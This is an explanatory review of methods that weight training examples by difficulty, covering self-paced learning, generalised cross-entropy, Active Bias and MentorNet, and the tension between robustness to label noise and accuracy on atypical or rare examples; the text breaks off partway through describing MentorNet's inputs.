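# Down-weighting hard or atypical training examples: self-paced weighting, MentorNet and the risks for robustness

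## What it means to weight a training example

In supervised machine learning, a model learns from labelled examples. Ordinary training counts them all equally, but example weighting gives some more influence on the model than others. One long-standing family of methods gives less influence to the examples the model currently gets wrong, on the grounds that many of them are mislabelled. Critics reply that some of these examples are correctly labelled but unusual, and that a model trained less on unusual cases will do badly on them later.

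Wrong labels are common enough to worry about. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (Pellegrino, Szczecina and Fieguth, 2025) reports that well-established benchmark datasets typically have label error rates of 5% or more. The rate depends a lot on how people collect the labels. The paper describes CIFAR-10N, for which paid online workers relabelled a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The majority vote of three workers differed from the original label 9% of the time. The figure rose to 40% when a wrong answer from any of the three was used as the label.

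### Probability, loss and weight

A classifier that sorts photographs of farm animals into ten kinds computes ten scores for each photograph, one per kind, and converts them into ten probabilities that add up to 1. The predicted probability, $p$, is the probability the model gives to the label recorded in the data. If the recorded label is "horse" and the model gives horse 0.95, then $p = 0.95$. If somebody mislabeled a donkey as "horse", $p$ is still the probability of horse.

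The usual measure of a model's error on one example is the cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the example's label. The loss is zero when $p = 1$ and grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0. A hard example is one with high loss or, equivalently, low $p$.

Training proceeds in small steps, each of which moves the model's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Let $z_y$ be the score of the recorded label. Since $p = e^{z_y} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$, the loss equals $-z_y + \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$, and its derivative with respect to $z_y$ is $p - 1$. The example therefore pulls its own label's score up with strength $1 - p$ and pulls the other nine scores down by amounts that add up to $1 - p$. This pull is 0.05 at $p = 0.95$ and nineteen times as strong, 0.95, at $p = 0.05$, so hard examples already pull hardest in ordinary training, before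 any weights are added.

*Active Bias* (Chang, Learned-Miller and McCallum, 2017) derives the same factor for logistic regression, a simple two-class model in which the step is exactly $1 - p$ times the input. In a deep network, the layers beneath the scores also affect how far the parameters move, so $1 - p$ is exact for the score but only a rough guide to the size of the parameter step.

A weighted loss multiplies each example's loss by a number of its own:

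$$L = \sum_i v_i \cdot \text{loss}_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the example weight, and the pull on the label's score becomes $v_i(1 - p_i)$. A weight of 0 drops the example, and a weight of 2 has the same effect, on average, as showing it twice as often. Chang and colleagues keep the average weight at 1 so that the weighting doesn't change the overall size of the steps.

A very simple way to favour easy examples is to set each weight equal to $p$:

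| Predicted probability | Loss | Pull with weight 1 | Pull with weight $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Examples on which the model is uncertain now influence training the most, and an example it gets badly wrong has no more influence than one it already gets right with high confidence.

Weighting by $p$ can slow learning and lower accuracy even when every label is right. It produces, up to a constant factor, the same training steps as a different loss called mean absolute error. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, trained an image classifier with each loss on clean data from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Cross-entropy reached 39.92% test accuracy after 7 passes through the data, while mean absolute error never got above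 38.29% in 2,000 passes. With a hundred classes, nearly every example starts out near $p = 0.01$, so weighting by $p$ makes the early steps depend mostly on the few examples whose $p$ happens to rise first. Zhang and Sabuncu conclude that cross-entropy's emphasis on hard examples is desirable with clean labels but causes overfitting with wrong ones. The exact gap is specific to their set-up, but the trade-off follows from the gradient.

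The weight in the table is constant during each training step, but Pellegrino and colleagues write it into the loss, as $-p^{\gamma} \log p$, and differentiate the whole expression. With $\gamma = 1$, the slope of this loss changes sign at $p \approx 0.37$. Below that point, training pushes the model away from the recorded label, whereas a small constant weight would only weaken the pull toward it. Their loss reverses the weighting in the older focal loss, which multiplies cross-entropy by $(1 - p)^{\gamma}$ and so emphasizes difficult examples more than ordinary training does.

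### Four reasons for a high loss

Suppose the farm-animal classifier has a high loss on a photograph of a horse. This could have happened for at least four reasons.

The label may be wrong. If someone labelled a horse as a donkey and the model gives "donkey" a probability of 0.05, every training step towards that label makes the model worse. The example should then have a weight of zero, unless someone can correct the label.

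A training example can also be correctly labelled but atypical, such as a photo of a horse standing chest-deep in the sea when almost no other image in the data looks like it. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) defines atypical examples as rare but valid members of the distribution the data came from, and adds that practitioners shouldn't necessarily discard them and may need to gather more. *A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2021) contrasts an uncommon picture of a horse with a horse mislabelled as a donkey. A model can give both labels a low probability, but more data or more weight helps with the uncommon picture, while the mislabelled one needs cleaning or down-weighting.

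The input may also be ambiguous, as when an animal is so far off in fog that careful people disagree about what it is. If 60% of such photographs are labeled "horse" and 40% "donkey", the best a model can do is assign probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and its average loss on them cannot fall below 0.67 however long it trains. Changing the weights of these examples does not supply the missing information. Medicine has many similar cases. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, point out that an early melanoma may resemble a harmless mole, and that even experienced dermatologists may disagree until a laboratory has examined the tissue.

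Finally, an example may have a high loss because the model has not learned it yet. An untrained ten-class model assigns each class a probability of about 0.1, so even a photograph of a plain brown horse in a field has a loss of about 2.3, which will fall with ordinary training. Pellegrino and colleagues begin with ordinary cross-entropy because their weighting would throw away many correct examples if applied from the first step. Some correct examples take a long time to learn. In *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting*, Maini, Garg and colleagues (2022) mixed CIFAR-10 photographs with much simpler images of handwritten digits and found that many correctly labelled photographs took as long to learn as mislabelled ones.

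Seedat and colleagues count one more kind, the outlier, which comes from outside the intended data, such as a tractor in a dataset of animals. None of the ten labels fits a tractor, so for weighting purposes it belongs with the mislabeled examples.

A mislabelled horse image and a correctly labelled image of a horse at sea can have the same loss, but the first should get a weight of zero and the second a weight above 1. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says that the need to separate atypical examples from noise is under-appreciated, and warns that confusing them can make a model overfit to errors and learn too little from valid but unusual examples.

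### Kinds of label noise

How often a wrong label produces a high loss depends on how the errors arise. Researchers distinguish three patterns of label noise.

Under uniform noise with error rate $\eta$, a label stays correct with probability $1 - \eta$ and changes to each of the other $K - 1$ classes with probability $\eta/(K-1)$. With ten kinds of animal and an error rate of 18%, a horse is labeled a donkey 2% of the time and a hen 2% of the time. Class-dependent noise, which many papers call asymmetric, lets the probability vary with the true class and the wrong one. Horses may be labeled as donkeys far more often than as hens, but every horse has the same probability of each error. Instance-dependent noise lets the probability vary with the input, so a long-eared horse in bad light is more likely than a racehorse in sunshine to be labeled a donkey.

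Uniform label noise is the easiest case for any method that relies on loss. Most of the wrong labels are implausible, such as "hen" on a picture of a horse, so even a partly trained model gives them a very low probability and their loss is high. Instance-dependent errors are concentrated where classes look alike. Correct labels have high losses there too, and some wrong labels get a fairly high $p$, such as "donkey" on a picture of a horse that looks like one.

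Published tests have mostly used the easier case, in which label noise does not depend on the example. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) said that instance-dependent noise had been neglected because it is hard to model. In 2024, Seedat and colleagues found that work on difficulty measures still relied mainly on uniform noise. Some newer work uses instance-dependent noise. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025), for example, treats it as the better model of real annotation errors and generates it from a model's own predictions and uncertainty.

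### Ordering examples versus down-weighting them

People often confuse two ways of favouring easy examples. A curriculum shows the easy examples first and the hard ones later, while permanent down-weighting keeps the hard ones at low weight until training ends.

*Curriculum Learning* (Bengio, Louradour and colleagues, 2009), which brought the idea of a curriculum into its modern form, defines it in terms of weights. Each example $z$ has a weight $W_\lambda(z)$ between 0 and 1, where $\lambda$ runs from 0 at the start of training to 1 at the end. As $\lambda$ increases, no weight may fall and the mix of examples must grow steadily more diverse. At $\lambda = 1$, every weight equals 1, so a method that still down-weights hard examples at the end of training isn't a curriculum by this definition.

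In their best-known experiment, they trained a network to tell rectangles, ellipses and triangles apart. The easy set held only squares, circles and equilateral triangles. The network had the lowest error when it trained on the easy set for the first half of the 256 permitted passes and then switched to the full variety of shapes. Training on both sets mixed together did significantly worse, so the extra examples don't explain the gain. Training on the easy set alone gave poor results.

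In the same paper, Bengio and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on 50 points from two overlapping clouds. Leaving out the points on the wrong side of the ideal boundary cut the error from 17.1% to 16.3%, so permanently dropping hard examples did help here. But they identified those points with the ideal classifier, which nobody has in practice. Self-paced learning, a later method, uses the current model's own loss instead.

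The term "curriculum" has since become looser. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *MentorNet*, use it for any scheme of example weights, including schemes that leave some examples at zero. Work on language models can also combine ordering examples with nearly leaving some out. Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Random Sampling*, tested easy-to-hard training in pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text. With a fixed set of text, most of their orderings gave an early advantage that narrowed by the end. In another experiment, they drew text from a large pool divided into ten equal groups by difficulty. When they measured difficulty by perplexity, which is the exponential of a model's average loss, the formula for the best schedule gives the easiest tenth 26% of the training budget and the hardest tenth about 0.3%. The benefit may come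 more from nearly omitting the hardest text than from the order. Zhang and colleagues suspect that much high-perplexity text is noisy.

Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, avoided the confusion by keeping the same text samples and changing only their order. They describe earlier results on such curricula as mixed. In their runs, easy-to-hard ordering made training steadier in small models, but the difference was smaller at 410 million parameters. Results on ordering are weak evidence of what happens when hard examples never get full weight in training.

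### Two meanings of robustness

Both sides of the dispute say they want robust models. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) observes that different communities' understandings of the word overlap only a little. In work on label noise, a method is robust if it stays accurate when some training labels are wrong. In work on rare groups and shifted data, a model is robust if it stays accurate when the mix of cases changes. Researchers often measure this second kind of robustness by worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the subgroup the model handles worst.

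A model can gain on one measure and lose on the other. Suppose 95% of test photographs show horses on grass and 5% show horses on beaches. A model that scores 98% on grass and 40% on beaches averages 95.1%. Another that scores 99% on grass and 20% on beaches averages 95.05%. The averages differ by only 0.05 percentage points, though the second model is half as accurate on beaches. If half the photographs showed beaches instead, the models would average 69% and 59.5%.

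Grass here is a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in most of the training data but not in general. The standard test for such cues is Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background mostly matches the type of bird. A waterbird on land gets a high loss from a model that has learned to look at backgrounds. Many methods for raising worst-group accuracy therefore give high-loss examples more weight, the reverse of what the label-noise methods do. Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026) describe a problem with this approach in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. When labels are noisy, many of the high-loss examples are mislabelled pictures, and these get the extra weight too.

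Noise-aware training can also protect some groups less than others. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) reports a test of three such methods on CIFAR-10 images, with an artificial minority group making up 30% of the data. The test measured calibration, which is how well a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right. Calibration for the majority held up until about a quarter of the labels were wrong, but calibration for the minority was sensitive to label errors even at low rates. This shows that a method can be robust to label noise for the majority but not for a minority. The test used only one dataset with artificial groups, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

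Chang and colleagues noted in 2017 that favouring easy examples tends to work when data are noisy and favouring hard ones when data are clean, but that people often don't know which kind they have. There are three views on what to do. One is that training should favour easy examples when nobody has cleaned the data, because the chance that a high loss means a wrong label is high enough to justify it. Another is that no fixed rule suits every dataset and every stage of training, so a second network, such as MentorNet, should learn the weights. The third is that hard examples with correct labels teach a model what it most lacks, so training should keep them at full weight or more and handle wrong labels another way.

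## The case for favouring easy examples

A large neural network can fit any set of labels, including random ones. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports experiments that replaced the labels of a training set with random ones and left every training setting unchanged. Standard image networks still reached perfect accuracy on the training data. They also fitted training sets in which only some of the labels were random, but their error on new CIFAR-10 images rose towards 90%, the error rate of random guessing among ten classes, as the share of random labels approached 100%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, still cites the result as showing that neither natural data nor the training algorithm prevents a network from fitting random labels.

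A network that trains long enough on noisy data will learn the wrong labels along with the right ones. The case for favouring easy examples starts from the order in which the network learns the two kinds of label.

### Networks learn shared patterns first

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network for one pass through the data from each of 100 random starting points. With real data, the network got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. With random data, the examples differed much less in difficulty. When the researchers randomised between 20% and 80% of the training labels, accuracy on held-out data peaked before accuracy on the training data got high, then fell as the network fitted the random labels.

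The arithmetic of a training step suggests why. In the animal classifier with 18% uniform noise, 82% of horse photographs are labelled "horse" and 2% are labelled "donkey", while an untrained model gives each label a probability of 0.1. Photographs that look alike move the scores together, so at first the scores follow the average pull over all of them. This average is 0.82 − 0.1 = 0.72 on the "horse" score and 0.02 − 0.1 = −0.08 on the "donkey" score. The model learns to call all of these animals horses, including the ones labelled "donkey", and its loss on the wrong labels goes up. To fit a wrong label, it has to learn features that distinguish that photograph from all the other horses, and only that photograph pulls it in that direction.

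Favouring easy examples works as long as the correct label is the most common one among examples that look alike. With uniform noise and $K$ classes, that holds for any error rate below $(K-1)/K$, or 90% for ten classes. If annotators only confuse horses with donkeys, the limit is 50%. If they label most long-eared horses "donkey", the model will learn "donkey" for those animals first, and the correct labels will have high loss.

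Measurements during training fit this account. Zhang and Sabuncu trained a network on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise and tracked the average predicted probability of the wrong labels. It stayed small at first and grew quickly once the network began to overfit. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Regularly Truncated M-estimators for Learning with Noisy Labels*, studied the harder case of 30% instance-dependent noise. They found that the share of correct labels fell almost steadily as the loss rose, although some wrong labels still had a low loss.

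Many methods therefore use the small-loss rule, which treats low-loss examples as correctly labelled and drops or down-weights the rest. A common schedule keeps every example at first, then gradually lowers the share it keeps to $1 - \tau$, where $\tau$ is the estimated share of wrong labels. Keeping every example early on does little harm, because the network isn't fitting the wrong labels yet. But the schedule needs a value for $\tau$, and Xia and colleagues point out that this is hard to estimate when the noise depends on the input.

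### Self-paced learning

Kumar, Packer and Koller proposed self-paced learning in 2010. It treats the example weights as something to optimise along with the model. Meng, Zhao and Jiang (2015), in *What Objective Does Self-paced Learning Indeed Optimize?*, give the objective in a general form, of which the original version is

$$\min_{\theta,\; v \in [0,1]^n} \; \sum_i v_i \,\ell_i(\theta) \; - \; \lambda \sum_i v_i$$

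Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, and $\lambda$ is a threshold that the user sets. The second term lowers the objective by $\lambda$ for each example kept. Without it, setting every weight to zero would minimise the objective, and the model would learn nothing.

The algorithm alternates between two steps while the user slowly raises $\lambda$. The first step holds the model fixed and solves for the weights. Example $i$ contributes $v_i(\ell_i - \lambda)$, which is linear in $v_i$, so the minimum is at one end of the range. The best weight is 1 if the loss is below $\lambda$ and 0 if it is above. (At exactly $\lambda$, the weight makes no difference.) The second step holds the weights fixed and trains the model on the examples that remain.

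Since the loss is $-\log p$, the rule keeps an example when $p > e^{-\lambda}$. A threshold of 0.69 keeps the examples to which the model gives a probability above 0.5, and a threshold of 2.3 keeps those above 0.1. If $\lambda$ rises until every example is included, self-paced learning is a way of ordering the examples. The protection against wrong labels depends on stopping $\lambda$ earlier, so that the hardest examples remain excluded.

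Replacing the credit with a curved function of $v_i$ makes the weights fall gradually instead of cutting off sharply. For example, the weight can be $v = 1 - \ell/\lambda$ for losses below $\lambda$ and 0 above it. Meng and colleagues require only that the weight falls as the loss rises and increases with $\lambda$.

Early tests of self-paced learning had mixed results. Meng and colleagues tested it on 91,223 YouTube videos in 239 categories. A program had assigned the training labels by searching each video's title and description for category names. A standard classifier trained on all the videos scored 0.469 on mean average precision, which measures how well a system ranks the right videos first. Plain self-paced learning scored 0.414. It beat the standard classifier, with a score of 0.533, only when the researchers added outside information about which groups of videos probably had trustworthy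 labels. Chang and colleagues tried self-paced learning on CIFAR-10 and found that it usually made no difference and was sometimes sensitive to the schedule.

### The robust loss behind the weights

Meng and colleagues also explained what self-paced learning optimises. Let $v(\ell)$ be any rule whose weight falls as the loss rises, and define a new loss as the area under that rule:

$$\rho(\ell) = \int_0^{\ell} v(l)\, dl$$

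The slope of $\rho$ at a loss $\ell$ is $v(\ell)$, so by the chain rule the gradient of $\rho(\ell_i)$ with respect to the model's parameters is $v(\ell_i)$ times the gradient of $\ell_i$. Down-weighting hard examples is therefore the same as training on a loss that flattens out. The sharp cut-off gives $\rho(\ell) = \min(\ell, \lambda)$. With $\lambda = 3$, an example with a loss of 10 and one with a loss of 3 both add 3 to the training objective, and slightly increasing either loss doesn't change it.

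The alternating algorithm also makes steady progress on this flattened loss. Because $v$ falls, $\rho$ bends downwards and lies on or below each of its tangent lines:

$$\rho(\ell) \le \rho(\ell_0) + v(\ell_0)(\ell - \ell_0)$$

Here $\ell_0$ is the loss under the current model. Minimising the weighted loss is the same as minimising the right-hand side summed over all examples. This sum equals the total of $\rho$ at the current model and is never below it elsewhere, so reducing the sum also reduces the total of $\rho$. With $\lambda$ fixed, the total therefore never increases. Ma, Liu and Meng (2017) proved in *On Convergence Property of Implicit Self-paced Objective* that the process converges to critical points of this total under mild conditions.

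Statisticians have used flattened losses for decades. An M-estimator minimises a sum $\sum_i \rho(r_i)$, where $r_i$ is the distance between the estimate and observation $i$. Suppose five people measure a horse's height in centimetres and write down 150, 152, 155, 158 and 1600, the last with an extra zero. Minimising the squared distances gives the mean, which is 443. Minimising the absolute distances gives the median, 155. Capping each squared distance at 400, so that observations more than 20 cm away no longer affect the estimate, gives 153.75, the mean of the other four values.

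The capped version and self-paced learning share a weakness. A flattened loss can have several local minima, and the starting point determines which one the search finds. If the search starts at 1600, the other four measurements are all more than 20 cm away, so they have no effect and the search stays at 1600. Early learning is so important to the argument because a network that has spent some time in ordinary training usually starts near the pattern of the majority, and from there the rule drops the examples it should.

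Xia and colleagues adapted several M-estimators to noisy labels. One, based on Welsch's estimator, uses $\rho(\ell) = 1 - e^{-\ell/\alpha^2}$, where $\alpha$ controls how quickly the loss flattens. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and substituting $\ell = -\log p$ gives $\rho = 1 - p$ and a weight of $e^{-\ell} = p$. Weighting each example by its predicted probability is therefore also an M-estimator.

### Weighting by predicted probability

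Weighting an example by $p$, the probability the model gives its recorded label, changes the size of the gradient on that label's score from $1-p$ to $p(1-p)$. Zhang and Sabuncu proposed generalised cross-entropy as a compromise between this weighting and ordinary cross-entropy. Its loss is $(1 - p^q)/q$ for some $q$ between 0 and 1, and its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by $p^q$. The loss approaches cross-entropy as $q$ approaches 0, and at $q = 1$ it weights examples by $p$. Zhang and Sabuncu mostly used $q = 0.7$.

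| Predicted probability | Ordinary pull, $1-p$ | Pull with weight $p^{0.7}$ | Pull with weight $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.093 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.039 | 0.0099 |

The pull $p^q(1-p)$ is greatest at $p = q/(1+q)$. That is 0.5 when the weight is $p$ and about 0.41 when $q = 0.7$.

Wrong labels disturb ordinary training most in its late stages, when the model has learned the pattern well. Suppose a batch contains 90 correctly labelled photographs at $p = 0.9$ and 10 mislabelled ones at $p = 0.01$. In ordinary training, the correct labels have a total pull of 9 and the wrong ones 9.9, so a tenth of the data has more than half of the influence. Weighting each example by $p$ changes the totals to 8.1 and 0.099, which removes nearly all of the disturbance.

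There is also a proof for uniform noise, which Zhang and Sabuncu take from earlier work by Ghosh and colleagues. The loss $1-p$ has an unusual property: if you add it up over all $K$ possible labels for one photograph, the total is always $K - 1$, whatever the model predicts. Now take ten classes and 18% noise, and write $\ell$ for the loss on the true label. The expected loss on the noisy label is

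$$0.82\,\ell + 0.02\,(9 - \ell) = 0.8\,\ell + 0.18$$

The expected loss under the noisy labels is the loss on the true label, scaled down and shifted by a constant, so the model that is best on the true labels is also best on the noisy ones, given enough data. The same argument works for any uniform error rate below $(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. It fails for cross-entropy, because the total loss over the ten labels has no upper limit. A model that confidently and correctly identifies a horse incurs a very large loss whenever the image is mislabelled "donkey".

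The proof is about which model is best, though, and training may never find that model, because weighting by $p$ learns so slowly when there are many classes. Zhang and Sabuncu compared the options at several noise levels, with five runs each. These are their average test accuracies at 40% noise, in percent:

| Data and noise | Cross-entropy | Weight $p^{0.7}$ | Weight $p^{0.7}$, dropping $p \le 0.5$ | Weight $p$ |
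|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, uniform | 81.9 | 87.1 | 87.6 | 67.0 |
| CIFAR-100, uniform | 48.2 | 61.8 | 62.6 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-10, class-dependent | 80.1 | 76.7 | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Under uniform noise, the compromise beats both extremes by a wide margin. The version that also drops examples with $p$ at or below 0.5 does slightly better still. Zhang and Sabuncu note that its algorithm resembles self-paced learning. They started dropping examples only after 40 of the 120 passes through CIFAR-10, because nearly every example has a low $p$ at the start.

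In the last row, the noise swapped labels between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and the smooth weighting did worse than no weighting. When 40% of cat pictures have the label "dog", a model that has learned the pattern gives "dog" a probability of about 0.4 on a typical cat. A mislabelled cat then gets a weight of $0.4^{0.7}$, or 0.53, which barely protects the model from the wrong label.

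Some of the slow learning may come from the formula that turns scores into probabilities. In *Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy*, Bondugula, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) attribute the poor results of generalised cross-entropy on complex datasets to a non-convex optimisation problem, which can have misleading local minima. They replace the usual formula with one that depends on $q$, which makes the problem convex in the scores. They report faster convergence and strong accuracy on benchmark datasets, especially with noisy labels.

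*Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels* (Birrell and Ebrahimi, 2025) also derives weights that are powers of $p$. Its training procedure chooses the example weights that minimise the loss, subject to a limit on how far they can move from equality. If that distance is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the best weights are proportional to $e^{-\ell/c} = p^{1/c}$, where the limit determines $c$.

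Birrell and Ebrahimi prove that the true labels are the only solution if the budget is $-\log(1-r)$, where $r$ is the error rate. This is exactly the budget needed to drop a fraction $r$ of the examples and weight the rest equally. A model that predicts the true labels can use it to drop every mislabelled example, which brings its loss to zero. To reach zero loss, any other model would have to drop more examples than the budget allows.

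The theorem assumes unlimited data, a model family that can represent the true labels, and a labelling error rate that is the same for every input. It allows the wrong label to depend on the input, but in real data the error rate usually depends on the input too.

Weighting by $p$ has since returned in language models, in a method called Dynamic Fine-Tuning.

### Easy, hard and uncertain examples compared

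Chang and colleagues ran one of the more careful comparisons in their 2017 paper introducing Active Bias. Each trial began with a few passes of ordinary training. The program then recorded the probability $p$ that the model gave each example's correct label every time the example came up, and used this record to set the weights. It based the weights on the average past $p$ to favour easy examples, or on 1 minus that average to favour hard ones. The researchers themselves proposed favouring examples whose $p$ had varied most between passes, arguing that a model learns little from examples it always gets right or always gets wrong.

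The table shows test error in percent, with standard errors. For OntoNotes, a text dataset used here for finding names, the error is 1 minus the F1 score, which combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its answers that are correct.

| Data | Unweighted | Favouring hard | Favouring easy | Favouring varying predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.54 ± 0.01 | 0.48 ± 0.01 | 0.56 ± 0.01 | 0.48 ± 0.01 |
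| MNIST, 10% of labels reassigned | 0.81 ± 0.01 | 0.92 ± 0.01 | 0.72 ± 0.01 | 0.61 ± 0.02 |
| CIFAR-100, 63-layer network | 30.70 ± 0.06 | 31.57 ± 0.09 | 29.92 ± 0.09 | 30.02 ± 0.08 |
| OntoNotes | 17.80 ± 0.05 | 17.65 ± 0.06 | 18.40 ± 0.05 | 17.82 ± 0.03 |

On MNIST, favouring hard examples worked better with the original labels, but favouring easy ones worked better after 10% of the labels were reassigned to add noise. These differences are many times the standard errors, which come from 20 trials. On OntoNotes, which had no added noise, favouring easy examples raised the error from 17.80% to 18.40%, so the method can do harm on reasonably clean data, though the harm here was small. CIFAR-100 had no added noise either, yet favouring easy examples helped, so clean labels don't guarantee that hard examples deserve more weight.

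The headline figures overstate how well every method does, because they use the best test result from any pass in each trial, and nobody can pick the best pass that way in practice. Chang and colleagues also report the average over the last ten passes. On noisy MNIST, these averages support favouring easy examples more strongly: test error is 1.15% unweighted, 1.59% favouring hard examples, 0.80% favouring easy ones and 0.84% favouring those with varying predictions. Favouring easy examples now does slightly better than the last of these, the researchers' own method.

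The network that favoured hard examples fitted all but 0.29% of the noisy training labels, so it had learned nearly all of the wrong ones. The network that favoured easy examples left 9.01% unfitted. If the reassigned labels were drawn from all ten digits, a tenth of them would have been right by chance, and about 9% of all labels would have been wrong. This second network therefore seems to have learned the correct labels without fitting the wrong ones.

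Another possible explanation for the gain from favouring easy examples is shorter training steps. Easy examples have small gradients, so favouring them shortens the steps, and shorter steps late in training often improve accuracy by themselves. Chang and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the gain, but doubt that it explains all of it because their CIFAR runs already shortened the steps aggressively.

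### Why fixed weights fade and shrinking ones can last

Weights may not matter if a network can fit every label, because a weighted loss with positive weights is close to zero when the model fits everything. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested this with fixed weights for whole classes. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs for 1,000 passes through the training data, with weights from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. The weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs early in training, but there was no clear relationship by the end.

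Flipping 5% of the training labels didn't change this, and neither did switching to text. In the text experiment, which fine-tuned BERT, a language model from 2018, the effect of the most extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle, though people typically fine-tuned BERT for three or four. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeats several of the experiments and reaches the same conclusion.

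The shape of cross-entropy explains the fading. Once a two-class network classifies an example correctly, its loss on that example is roughly $e^{-m}$, where the margin $m$ is the correct class's score minus the other class's. Multiplying the loss by 256 gives $256\,e^{-m} \approx e^{-(m - 5.5)}$, so an example with a weight of 256 has about the same loss as an unweighted example whose margin is 5.5 smaller. If the network can fit the data, training makes the margins grow without limit, and a difference of 5.5 eventually becomes negligible.

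Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved a version of this for weights that stay between $1/M$ and $M$ for some constant $M$. For a linear model on data it can separate, the weights affect how fast the model reaches its final decision boundary but not where that boundary is. The distance to that boundary shrinks only in proportion to $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so the effect of the weights can take a very long time to fade. The fading also depends on the loss. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) shows that losses with a slower, polynomial decline respond better to weights. With such a loss, a weight multiplies the margin by a constant factor instead of shifting it by a constant amount, and this effect doesn't fade.

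*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to weights that change during training. Its simplest case is a linear model with more parameters than examples. Whatever the weights are, every training step adds some combination of the training inputs to the parameters, and if the inputs are linearly independent, only one such combination fits all the labels. Weighted and unweighted training therefore end at the same model if the training error goes to zero. Zhai and colleagues guarantee this by assuming that every example's weight settles at a positive value. They also find that regularisation, a penalty on large parameters, changes the outcome only if it's strong enough to make the model fit the training data noticeably worse.

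A weight has a lasting effect, then, if it leads the network to leave some examples unfitted, which is the purpose of favouring easy examples. Weights that shrink as $p$ falls do this much better than fixed ones. A mislabelled example with a fixed weight still has the most influence on training when its $p$ is lowest. If the weight is $p$ instead, training on the correct examples lowers $p$ for the mislabelled one, which reduces its influence and lets $p$ fall further.

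If only the recorded label's score moves, at a speed equal to its pull, $p$ takes about 5.6 units of time to climb from 0.01 to 0.5 in ordinary training, and about 10 units to reach 0.5 from 0.0001. With a weight of $p$, the same climbs take about 108 and 10,000 units respectively. A fixed weight of one half would only double the ordinary times.

But 10,000 units is still a finite time. The loss $1-p$, like cross-entropy, reaches its minimum when the network fits every label, so a smooth weight only postpones the fitting of wrong labels. Only a weight of exactly zero stops a wrong label from influencing training. Zhang and Sabuncu trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise for 100 passes, long after it had started to overfit, and found that final accuracy was higher the faster the weight fell towards zero. Accuracy was 64.8% with the weight $p^{0.7}$, hardly better than the 62.4%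 that earlier researchers had reported for cross-entropy in the same set-up. It was 74.3% with the weight $p$, and 79.1% when examples with $p$ at or below 0.5 were dropped.

The easy-example weights in Active Bias are much milder than any of these. Chang and colleagues add a constant equal to the average $p$ before rescaling, so no weight can fall below 0.5. According to Xu and colleagues' theory, the effect of such weights should fade in a network that can fit all its training data. The weights still worked on noisy MNIST, where training stopped after 80 passes and regularisation limited how closely the network could fit the data. On the text datasets, Chang and colleagues had to use smaller networks with more regularisation, because the original networks memorised the training data too easily for the method to help.

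## The case for a learned weighting network: MentorNet and its successors

Someone has to choose the shape and settings of a fixed weighting rule, such as the threshold in self-paced learning or the power of $p$ in generalised cross-entropy. Chang and colleagues' tests showed that the right choice depends on the data, but people often don't know how noisy their labels are. Some researchers therefore train a second network to set the weights.

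### Why a fixed rule can fail

Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018) point out in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning* that researchers working on noisy labels favour examples with low losses, whereas those working on class imbalance favour examples with high losses, which are more likely to come from a rare class.

A dataset can have both rare classes and wrong labels. Suppose a farm dataset contains 5,000 horses and 50 donkeys, and annotators have labelled another 50 horses "donkey". A model that nearly always predicts "horse" has a high loss on all 100 images labelled "donkey". A rule that favours low losses drops the real donkeys along with the mislabelled horses, and a rule that favours high losses emphasises both. Ren and colleagues conclude that the problem is ill-defined without a small set of examples that shows what the model should get right.

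The stage of training matters too. A loss of 2.3 is normal for an untrained ten-class model, so early on it is hardly any evidence of a wrong label. The same loss is much stronger evidence late in training, when most examples have losses near 0.1. Jiang and colleagues object that preset schedules ignore such feedback from the model being trained, and they built MentorNet to use it.

### MentorNet's inputs and training loop

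MentorNet consists of two networks. The student is an image classifier, and the mentor computes a weight for each of the student's training examples. After training, the student makes predictions without the mentor.

The mentor takes four inputs for each example:

- the example's loss under the current student
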